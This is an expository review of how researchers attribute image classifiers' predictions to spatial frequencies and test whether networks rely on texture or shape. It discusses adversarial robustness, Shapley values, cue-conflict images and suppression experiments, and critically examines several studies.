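The most direct way to find the frequencies behind a prediction is to remove them one at a time and record how the score changes. This can miss frequencies the network uses, just as hiding regions one at a time can miss regions, because a single pattern often occupies several frequencies. Sharp black and white stripes that repeat every 16 pixels contain a wave of that length, a weaker one a third as long, and others shorter still. If the network can recognise the stripes from either of the two strongest waves, deleting only one may not change the score. Some researchers have therefore computed Shapley values for frequencies, or used the network's gradients to rank all the waves at once.

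Much of this work began as an attempt to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. A common limit on the change to each pixel value is 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%, which people rarely notice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds such changes by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error and cutting back any change that exceeds the limit. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Researchers call the resulting networks robust because they resist attacks better.

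### Removing one frequency at a time

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, adapted the sliding grey square to the spectrum. Their method, Occluded Frequency, replaces one component $i$ with zero or a random value, transforms the spectrum back into an image and records how far the class score falls:

$$O_i = f_y(x) - f_y\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(H_i)\bigr)$$

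$H_i$ is the altered spectrum, and $f_y$ is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. In practice they used the discrete cosine transform, which builds an image from cosines alone, so it involves no complex numbers and no pairs to keep together. They removed all components of the same frequency at once.

The lowest frequency had the highest average score in an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10 and in all the adversarially trained versions tested. This is unsurprising, because the lowest frequency carries the mean brightness, and deleting it usually changes the picture more than deleting any other. The middle and high frequencies had scores close to zero in the adversarially trained networks but not in the ordinary one.

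One example is more informative than the averages. In a picture that the ordinary network classified correctly, middle and high frequencies had the highest scores. When Wang and colleagues deleted the top-scoring frequencies one by one, the edited pictures looked almost unchanged to a person. Unequal energy can't explain a large fall in the score after such a small edit, so the network was sensitive to fine detail in that picture.

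### Shapley values for waves and bands

De Mijolla and colleagues used Shapley values to compare an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. A 32-by-32-pixel picture has 1,024 Fourier coefficients in each colour channel. They combined the three channels and treated each conjugate pair as one pattern, which leaves 514 patterns. With 10,000 random draws per pattern, and assuming two network runs per draw, one picture needs about ten million runs.

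They first explained both networks' predictions for one picture of a horse. The robust network's prediction depended only on low frequencies, while the ordinary network's also depended on high frequencies. They then attacked each network separately, using 100 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255. The robust network still predicted "horse", but the ordinary one now predicted "ship". Using Shapley values for the attacked picture, they attributed this mistake to high frequencies.

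These values describe the whole attacked picture, so they mix the horse's fine detail with the detail the attack added. A more direct test would split the added pattern into a coarse part and a fine part, add each separately to the original photograph, and see which one makes the model predict "ship".

De Mijolla and colleagues found the same contrast when they averaged the values over the dataset, which divides each network's accuracy among the frequencies. The ordinary network got more of its accuracy from high frequencies than the robust network did. Wang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by deleting frequencies. But both teams took their robust networks from the same public collection, so their agreement is more informative about the two methods than about robust networks in general.

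De Mijolla and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. They grouped the waves into 25 frequency bins, which reduced the number of runs to about 500,000 per picture. The robust network again depended mainly on low frequencies. An attack with a limit of 4/255 made the ordinary network classify a primate as an insect, and the Shapley values again attributed the error to higher frequencies.

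The heights of the CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet curves are not directly comparable because the researchers grouped the waves into bins at different stages. For CIFAR-10, they computed a Shapley value for each wave and then added up the values in each bin. For Restricted ImageNet, they formed the bins first and then computed one value for each bin. These methods can give different results. Suppose a score is 1 if waves A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise, and only A and B share a bin. Each wave has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding the values for A and B gives their bin 2/3. If A and B are instead treated as one pattern, there are only two patterns, and the bin gets 1/2.

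The same method can detect a repeating texture. De Mijolla and colleagues trained a ResNet on the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 47 classes, such as "banded" and "woven". The model classified 53.5% of new pictures correctly. They explained its predictions for randomly drawn pictures from several classes. The values for the banded and woven pictures had clear peaks at high frequencies that matched the spacing of the bands and threads. A peak at 0.1 cycles per pixel, for example, corresponds to bands 10 pixels apart. Pictures labelled "spiralled", "perforated" and "stratified" gave similar results. Pixel maps of the banded and woven pictures, made with integrated gradients, did not show whether colour, shape or texture was responsible.

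The peaks are good evidence that the network used the regular spacing, because random donor pictures are unlikely to contain the same strong wave. They are weaker evidence for the broader rule proposed by de Mijolla and colleagues, that low frequencies correspond to shapes and high frequencies to textures. A coarse texture, such as wide bands, can have a lower frequency than the edge of a small object.

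### When 4% of the waves are enough

Computing Shapley values for every wave in a large photograph would take too long. Liu and colleagues estimate that explaining a single dataset this way could take years in some cases. Their Fast Fourier Correlation method ranks all the waves much faster. With one gradient step, it took 0.07 seconds to process a batch of 128 photographs on ResNet-50.

They tested the ranking by deleting waves, starting with the lowest-ranked, until the predicted class changed. For a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, the top 4% of waves were enough to keep the original prediction for 80% of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 needed the top 15%. The experiment measured whether the prediction stayed the same, although their introduction describes the first result as correctly classifying 80% of the photographs. The networks misclassified about a fifth of the photographs before any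 waves were deleted, and these counted as successes if they kept their wrong labels.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coefficients, so 4% is about 6,000, which can still hold most of the photograph's energy. Under the approximation in the previous section, the 4% of waves closest to frequency zero, those below about 25 cycles per image, hold roughly two thirds of the energy, not counting the mean. A person can often recognise a blurred photograph that keeps most of its energy, too.

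The experiment shows that a well-chosen 4% of the waves is sufficient to preserve the prediction, but not that the network needs those particular waves, because a different 4% might also work. In experiments with regions, Jiang and colleagues found that one photograph usually had several sets of patches that were each sufficient. The result also doesn't show that the network ignores the remaining 96% of the waves when they are present, since they may raise or lower the score without changing which class comes first.

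Deleting the highest-ranked components first comes closer to testing whether they are necessary. When Liu and colleagues removed the top 10%, confidence in the original class fell almost to zero, so the prediction did depend on those components as a group. But removing them also removes most of the picture's energy, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the network's particular sensitivity to them.

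The same problem affects an otherwise appealing example, in which the transformer misclassified a photograph of a kite, a bird of prey, as a bustard. Deleting the 15 highest-ranked coefficients corrected the mistake. Liu and colleagues turned those coefficients back into an image and saw a yellow background. Yellow backgrounds are common in the dataset's pictures of bustards, whereas most of its kites appear against blue sky, so they infer that the network had treated the yellow as evidence for a bustard.

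That may be right, but when they tried this on many misclassified photographs, deleting the highest-ranked waves corrected 25% to 28% of the mistakes, and deleting the waves with the most energy worked about as well. Deleting random waves corrected 3%. Perhaps any edit that changes a picture's broad colours can correct this kind of mistake.

Their swapping experiment avoids leaving gaps in the spectrum by replacing some of a picture's frequency components with components from pictures of a target class. When they replaced 1% of the components for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the prediction changed to the target class in nearly 80% of cases for four of the ten classes, and in about a fifth for the most resistant class. A small number of components can therefore outweigh the rest of the picture in determining the prediction.

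These results have less independent support than the number of papers suggests. *Fourier Feature Attribution*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), reports that 8% of the components preserve 80% of a vision transformer's predictions, and that 10% preserve 70% of ResNet-50's. It uses an earlier scoring formula, but all five of its authors also worked on the paper that introduced Fast Fourier Correlation, and both papers apply similar methods to the same two networks.

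### Noise in one octave

An experimenter can also add noise to a band instead of removing it. In critical-band masking, a method from research on human vision and hearing, the experimenter adds noise to one narrow range of frequencies at a time and measures how much recognition worsens. The range in which noise impairs recognition is called the channel. Researchers express its width in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency.

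*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and neural networks recognise objects in photographs. People used a channel, or band of spatial frequencies, one octave wide, the same one they use to recognise letters and simple striped patterns. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives its range as 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were two to four times as wide, and the networks failed when the images contained noise at high and low frequencies that did not affect people.

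A network with a wide channel may not use all of the channel's frequencies to make a prediction. For example, a network might recognise an object from coarse waves but also respond strongly to fine ones. If a smooth photograph contains almost no fine waves, deleting the fine band will barely change the network's score, but adding noise to that band will change it a lot. The masking experiment shows which frequencies make the network vulnerable to noise, while deletion shows which frequencies in the picture contribute to the prediction.

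Subramanian and colleagues also found that the properties of the channel explained 51% of the variation between networks in shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape rather than texture. Among adversarially trained networks, the channel explained 66% of the variation in robustness. They suggest narrowing the channel to make networks more robust, although in their own results adversarial training made networks more robust and their channels even wider. They acknowledge that only further experiments could show whether the relationship is causal.

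No test of newer systems has yet been as well controlled. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They applied 78 alterations to each picture, including blur, noise, changes in brightness and covered regions, and sorted the alterations by the frequencies they changed most. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the correct answer, ignoring direction. CLEVR contains computer-generated scenes and GQA contains photographs.

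| Model and pictures | Low frequencies | Middle frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, CLEVR | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CLEVR | 1.32 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GQA | 0.93 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.20 |

High-frequency alterations had the smallest effect in three of the four tests. But they made up only about 4% of the cases, and the groups weren't matched for how strongly they altered the image. High-frequency alterations may have had less effect because they changed the image less.

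Bucarelli and colleagues offer a different explanation. They computed the Fourier transform of the model's attention map over the picture and found only 3% to 5% of its energy in the highest frequency band. However, the map for GQA has only 12 by 16 cells, so its finest horizontal wave has 8 cycles across the picture. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel is much finer than that, so the map can't show how the model responds to it.

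The effect of altering an image depends on the question asked about it. With the larger model, adding polite filler to a question reduced the variance of the shifts by 70% on GQA and 81% on CLEVR, even though the pictures were the same. The results of a frequency test on such a model therefore apply to the particular questions asked, and may change with the wording.

### Are robust networks robust because they use low frequencies?

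Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks resist attacks because they depend more on low frequencies. This is plausible. If a wave's energy falls with the square of its frequency, a wave with 4 cycles per image has 14 times the amplitude of one with 56. A change just large enough to cancel the finer wave would alter the coarser one by only 7%, so a network that ignored fine detail would seem hard to fool with small changes.

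One of their arguments is mathematical. They prove that the total change to the pixels is at least as large as the change to the lowest-frequency coefficient, and infer that an attacker who must keep the change small will prefer high frequencies. But the same bound holds for every frequency $k$:

$$|X_k - X'_k| = \Bigl|\sum_n (x_n - x'_n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\Bigr| \le \sum_n |x_n - x'_n|$$

The bound therefore gives the attacker no reason to prefer one frequency over another.

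They also measured four attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images and found the largest changes at middle and high frequencies. However, they divided the change in each frequency component by the component's original size. If an attack changes every component by 0.5, a low-frequency component of amplitude 16 changes by 3% and a high-frequency component of amplitude 1 changes by 50%. The attack then looks concentrated at high frequencies even though it changes all frequencies by the same amount.

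Later research found no fixed link between attacks and high frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) reports that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset and differ greatly between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. They also depend on the network. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) finds that attacks on ordinary networks do damage at both high and low frequencies, while attacks on robust networks work mainly at low ones. This makes sense, because an attack has to change something the network responds to. Wang and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 study in which low-frequency attacks defeated the best defences nearly as easily as undefended networks.

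There is better evidence that adversarially trained networks *rely* on low frequencies. According to *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, low-pass filtering the test pictures sharply reduces an ordinary network's accuracy, but robust networks mainly use the coarse content that remains. This reliance may also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the drop to robust networks ignoring useful fine detail.

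To test whether relying on low frequencies makes adversarially trained networks robust, researchers have to produce that reliance without adversarial training and then attack the network. *A Spectral Perspective* reports such a test, using networks trained on low-pass filtered images. These networks came to rely on low frequencies but had no resistance to a 20-step PGD attack. One possible reason is that their training images lacked fine detail, so the networks never learned to ignore it when an attacker added some. Another is that a network that relies on low frequencies can respond too strongly to small changes in them.

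The result also varies between datasets. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a network constrained to use low frequencies had no robustness on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it classified 41% of pictures correctly under a PGD attack. The paper also concludes that making a network rely on low frequencies is not necessary for robustness.

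A May 2026 study by Shao and colleagues tests the causal claim more thoroughly. It starts from an earlier finding that networks become more robust when they are trained partly to match human brain activity, which the researchers call neural guidance. They used seven networks, each guided by recordings from a different region of the visual system, and four controls: one without guidance, one guided by random signals, and two guided by recordings matched to the wrong pictures. All were ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes.

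To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, Shao and colleagues attacked it with PGD, kept the successful attacks and measured how the energy of the added patterns was distributed across frequencies. An attack that can change the image only slightly should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They compared these spectra with the gain in robustness across ten networks, using the unguided network as the baseline.

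The gains in robustness were larger in networks with more attack energy in the human channel, from 28 to 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98), and in those with more below 3.5 cycles (0.87). They were smaller in networks with more energy from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81). Energy between 7 and 14 cycles also went with lower robustness (−0.67), so the correlation did not rise or fall steadily with frequency.

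The researchers then tried to produce the same robustness without brain recordings. They trained new networks on ordinary photographs but replaced 30% or 50% of them with partly scrambled versions. In these versions, the phases in a chosen band stayed intact and the phases elsewhere became random:

$$\varphi' = \angle\bigl(M e^{i\varphi} + (1-M)e^{i\varphi_r}\bigr)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a wave's original phase, $\varphi_r$ is a random one, and $\angle$ takes the angle of the resulting complex number. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the band and falls smoothly to 0 outside it. Because the amplitudes stay the same, the other frequencies remain in the picture but no longer show where anything is. A network can therefore learn to disregard them, which it doesn't learn from low-pass pictures. The researchers trained five networks for each condition and tested them against attacks of seven strengths, up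 to a limit of 7/255.

| What the altered training pictures preserved or scrambled | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Preserved only the human channel | Lower, and lower still with more altered pictures |
| Preserved only low frequencies (three versions) | About the same or slightly higher |
| Preserved the human channel in some pictures and the lowest frequencies in others | Lower |
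| Scrambled only the human channel | Lower |
| Scrambled only frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower, by a larger amount |

The attack spectra shifted towards the chosen band, which showed that the training had changed the networks as intended. But directly promoting the human channel made the networks less robust, even though that channel had the strongest correlation with robustness. Networks trained to favour low frequencies became slightly more robust, but they gained much less robustness than the brain-guided networks, despite shifting much further towards low frequencies.

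Shao and colleagues therefore regard the change in frequencies as a side effect of learning more brain-like representations. This would also explain the near-perfect correlation with robustness. The guided networks form a series from early to late visual regions, and any property that changes steadily along the series will correlate with robustness, even if it doesn't contribute to robustness. In a separate comparison with brain recordings, most of the networks trained on scrambled pictures were hardly more brain-like than the ordinary network.

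The study doesn't directly refute the 2020 explanation, which was about adversarial training rather than neural guidance. The networks trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 pictures are closer to that case, and they also failed. Together, the two results make it unlikely that relying on low frequencies is enough to explain a robust network's resistance, although it may contribute, as it did on SVHN and in Shao and colleagues' low-frequency conditions.

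Shao and colleagues also measure reliance differently than Wang and colleagues and de Mijolla and colleagues do. An attack spectrum shows the frequencies at which tiny additions do the most harm, which may not be the frequencies that a prediction on a normal photograph depends on. Deleting frequency bands from test photographs, with equal energy removed each time, would show whether the brain-guided networks use the human channel more than ordinary networks do.

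## Testing for texture and shape

Texture and shape do not correspond to high and low frequencies, because a sharp outline contains waves of every frequency and the main wave of a coarse weave can have a low frequency. An experimenter testing whether a classifier depends on texture therefore needs a definition of texture that doesn't refer to scale.

### What makes a pattern a texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), a study of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), defines a texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics. This means that the statistics are about the same in every part of the region. They might include the average brightness, the contrast, or how often a light pixel has a dark one three places to its right. Two patches from a cow's flank give similar values, but a patch with the tip of a horn gives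 different ones, because the horn belongs to the cow's shape, which depends on where each part is.

Whether something counts as a texture depends on the size of the patch. A photograph of a hundred bottles side by side is a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, because any large enough patch contains a similar mix of necks, labels and gaps. Geirhos and colleagues used such photographs as the textures of manufactured objects. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has a stricter definition, which requires the pattern to repeat within patches of various sizes, as honeycomb does. It defines shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat, including local parts as well as the silhouette. An iPod and a comic book have similar rectangular outlines but different structures inside.

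### Two ways to keep a texture and lose the shape

Phase scrambling, described earlier, preserves a texture's main spacing and direction. More precisely, it preserves the average product of the values of two pixels a given distance and direction apart. It loses crisp lines and small recognisable elements, which depend on how the image's component waves line up.

Take a row of thin bright lines on a darker background: 12, 4, 4, 4, 12, 4, 4, 4. Its coefficients are $X_0 = 48$ and $X_2 = X_4 = X_6 = 16$, and the rest are zero. Shifting the phase of $X_2$ by a quarter turn, and that of its partner $X_6$ by the opposite quarter turn, gives

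8, 0, 8, 8, 8, 0, 8, 8.

The row still has a mean of 6, the same contrast and a pattern that repeats every four pixels, but it now has thin dark lines on a brighter background. Fully scrambling a photograph of a brick wall would leave cloudy noise in which only the spacing of the rows of bricks might still show. A classifier that fails on that noise may still rely on texture, because the edit has destroyed the individual bricks as well as the layout of the scene.

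Style transfer describes texture differently, using a neural network's internal filters. Lin and Maji (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Texture Representations*, set out the calculation. Let $f_j$ be the list of filter responses at position $j$ in one layer, for $N$ positions. The Gram matrix is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j f_j^{\top}$$

Each entry of the matrix measures how strongly two filters respond at the same place, averaged over the picture. Suppose a picture has four positions, and one filter responds to vertical edges and another to orange. If both filters respond with 1 at the first two positions and 0 elsewhere, all four entries of the matrix are 1/2. If the edges are at the first two positions and the orange is at the last two, the entry that pairs the filters is 0. The matrix records that a picture has orange stripes but not where they are, because rearranging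 the positions doesn't change the average.

To make a new picture with a given texture, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices match in several layers. Style transfer also takes a second picture, for its content, and keeps the responses $F$ of one layer close to those for that picture. Apart from a small term that keeps the result smooth, it minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert F(x) - F(x_{\text{content}})\rVert^2 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\lVert B_i(x) - B_i(x_{\text{texture}})\rVert^2$$

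A filter in a deep layer covers a large patch and can respond to something like an eye, so a Gram matrix can preserve many small shapes while discarding their positions. This makes the resulting textures more convincing than phase-scrambled images, but it also means a "texture" may contain parts of objects.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to test whether convolutional networks recognise objects by assembling edges into increasingly complete shapes or mostly by collecting local textures.

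The researchers first removed texture by turning images into black silhouettes and into line drawings made with an edge detector. Networks did much worse than people on both. This could mean that the networks need texture, but these pictures also look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, and that difference alone might explain the errors.

The researchers therefore created cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another:

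1. Collect 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. Collect 48 texture images, three per category. Keep only pictures that all four tested networks classify correctly.
2. For each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, make five images by style transfer, 1,280 in total.
3. Ask people and networks to assign each image to one of the 16 categories.
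4. Leave out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category. Count the answers that match the shape ($n_s$) and those that match the texture ($n_t$), and ignore all others.

The shape bias is then $n_s/(n_s + n_t)$. Ten of the study's 97 participants took part in this experiment. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participants clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

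| Observer | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In the best-known example, an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 predicted "Indian elephant" with probability 0.64. Its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

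In two control experiments, people told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as before, and people told to ignore shape still often chose the shape category. The researchers also found a texture bias in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images.

They then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the class in these pictures, and the network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. To check that the stylised pictures require information from larger areas, the researchers trained a network whose filters cover only 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10% of stylised ones, which supports that requirement. ResNet-50 can thus learn to rely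 on either texture or shape, which is good evidence that the texture bias came from the training data and not from convolution itself.

Training on both ordinary and stylised images, then fine-tuning on ImageNet, raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised images was more accurate than the one trained on ordinary photographs under most kinds of distortion, though not blur. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to its use of shape. But the training also exposed the network to many unusual colours and brush strokes, and that variety may have helped independently of shape.

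### Objections to cue conflict

The main challenge comes from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the choice between shape and texture leaves out colour, and that when cues conflict, a model may simply follow the more conspicuous one. They also raise three objections to the experiment's design.

First, the textures aren't pure. An image made from a boat's shape and a chair's texture also contains colours and pieces of contour from the chair. This follows from how Gram matrices work, and Kim and colleagues found statistical signs of it. Across many networks, the classes recognised well from stylised texture partly overlapped with those recognised well from pure shape. Accuracy on the stylised shapes also correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the "shape" in these images may mostly be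 local contour.

Burgert and colleagues also point out that style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks pool evidence from all positions, so the texture class has an advantage because it covers more of the image. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control experiment that supports this objection. They filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias weakened. They consider these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly distinct.

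The third objection is that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged answers based on shape. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their experiment but did not show cue-conflict images, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would have to be very large to explain a shape bias of 96%.

Kim and colleagues add that many of the images are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in individual images. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

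The shape bias formula does not reflect such failures. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside networks at lower and lower precision, shape bias rose even as the networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs. On a separate benchmark with clearer images, the networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

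Restricting the labels that networks can choose from, as the usual scoring does, also makes them look less biased towards texture. When convolutional networks could choose only among a limited set of labels, they identified 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures on average. With all of ImageNet's labels available, they identified 4% and 21%. Applying the bias formula to these averages gives 40% shape in the first case and 16% in the second.

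The new benchmark uses separate images for each cue, with ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The lower score is weaker evidence against a texture bias than it seems, because the shape and texture classes are different and the score partly depends on how hard the chosen classes are. The benchmark also measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, whereas cue-conflict images test which cue the network follows when both are present.

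### Suppressing one kind of pattern at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose measuring reliance by suppression, which means weakening one kind of pattern while keeping the others as intact as possible. Their main edits are:

- **Texture:** a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. It flattens faint variation and preserves strong edges.
- **Shape:** patch shuffling, which cuts the picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. A 3-by-3 grid is meant to disrupt global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid local shape as well.
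- **Colour:** conversion to greyscale.

They repeated many of the tests with an alternative edit for each pattern: Gaussian blurring for texture, rotating the squares for shape, and shuffling the colour channels for colour.

To check that the edits worked as intended, the researchers measured 800 ImageNet pictures before and after editing. Their texture score averages the share of energy at high frequencies and the variance of brightness within small windows. Their shape score averages the similarity of the edge maps and the correlation of the brightness gradients. A score of 1 means no measured loss.

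| Edit | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Non-local means (another smoothing filter) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Patch shuffling, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

They chose the bilateral filter because it offered the best balance between removing texture and preserving shape.

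The main experiment used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and could answer "not clear". The networks classified the same pictures. The table shows each observer's accuracy after each edit as a percentage of its original accuracy. The two ResNet50 networks have the same architecture, but the second was trained with a modern procedure that takes longer and alters the pictures in more varied ways. CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with their captions.

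| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
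| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. They add that modern training reduces this reliance, and that CLIP comes closest to people.

### Were the edits equally strong?

The bilateral filter left about half of the measured texture, while 6-by-6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape. A model that relied equally on texture and shape would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling, so the difference between 80% and 28% doesn't by itself show that shape matters more.

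The two scores aren't on a common scale, either. The shape score compares edges at the same positions before and after the edit. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that moving a picture sideways by five pixels lowers this score sharply, although the object is just as recognisable. After 6-by-6 shuffling, each square, about 37 pixels wide, stays intact and may contain a whole eye or wheel, so the shape score of 0.18 probably overstates the damage.

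The texture score measures fine detail rather than repetition, so it counts sharp outlines as texture and largely misses a coarse weave. The bilateral filter's effect also depends on contrast, so it can leave a zebra's bold stripes almost unchanged but blur a grey animal's outline against a grey rock.

People's accuracy also gives a measure of each edit's strength. People kept 97.9% of their accuracy after texture suppression, 96.5% after 3-by-3 shuffling and 76% after 6-by-6 shuffling. By this measure, 6-by-6 shuffling was much stronger than texture suppression, and 3-by-3 shuffling was closer to it. Yet 11 of the 12 networks lost *more* accuracy from texture suppression than from 3-by-3 shuffling. The basic ResNet50, for example, kept 79.5% of its accuracy after texture suppression and 83.2% after shuffling. Most of these differences are small, and two edits that barely affect people could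 still differ greatly in strength. But the comparison shows how much the conclusion depends on the size of the squares.

Patch shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet. The texture score cannot reflect this extra detail because Burgert and colleagues capped it at 1. They tested for the problem instead by copying only the two-pixel-wide borders between the squares from a shuffled picture onto the intact original. The table shows the percentage of accuracy kept with an 8-by-8 grid.

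| Network | Borders only | Full shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

Burgert and colleagues are right that the borders don't explain the whole effect, but for the two ResNet50 networks, the borders alone caused a loss half to two thirds as large as full shuffling did. Some of that loss may reflect real damage to shape, since the borders also interrupt contours.

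The results may also have been affected by the choice of pictures, because Burgert and colleagues mostly selected those that a ResNet50 had classified with the highest confidence. Confident predictions can often survive a mild edit, so this choice may have hidden some reliance on texture. In a separate test covering all of ImageNet's classes, a ResNet50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy under texture suppression, compared with 80% on the selected pictures. Part of this difference may come from ImageNet's thousand narrow classes, some of which, such as dog breeds, differ mainly in their coats. Under local shape suppression it kept 24%, and 88% of the classes lost more accuracy under local shape suppression than under texture suppression. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the selected pictures, but it still depends on how strong the edits are.

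The scoring rule widened the gap between networks and people. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category had a probability above 0.5, while people just picked a category. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the network's most probable category as its answer, ConvNeXtV2 kept 75% of its accuracy under local shape suppression, almost the same as people. The figure for the basic ResNet50 rose only to 36%.

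Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shape, texture and colour overlap, that their edits weaken a pattern without fully removing it, and that filtering and shuffling leave artefacts. They also warn that shuffling resembles some of the alterations used in training. The modern ResNet50 was trained on pictures with erased rectangles or with pieces pasted in from other pictures. Its improvement from 28% to 62% may therefore reflect training on incomplete objects rather than a weaker reliance on shape. Training on straight borders is a less likely cause, because the borders alone reduced both ResNet50 networks' performance about equally.

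### Matching edits by the damage they do

Jiang and colleagues compare the edits at strengths that do similar damage to the differences between categories. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe each picture by the strength of small waves at several scales in 21 regions, without using a neural network.
2. Find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories of unedited pictures.
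3. Calculate how far apart the categories are relative to the spread within them, $J = S_B/S_W$, for both unedited and edited pictures.
4. Calculate the Semantic Degradation Index, $\text{SDI} = 1 - J_{\text{edited}}/J_{\text{clean}}$.

If the scatter between categories is six times the scatter within them before an edit and three times afterwards, the index is 0.5. The researchers applied each edit at many strengths and plotted the networks' remaining accuracy against the index.

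Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks, using Gaussian blur to edit texture and grid distortion to edit shape. Grid distortion bends a picture smoothly, so it avoids the false edges that patch shuffling creates. At similar index values, all five networks kept less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found. Transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both edits.

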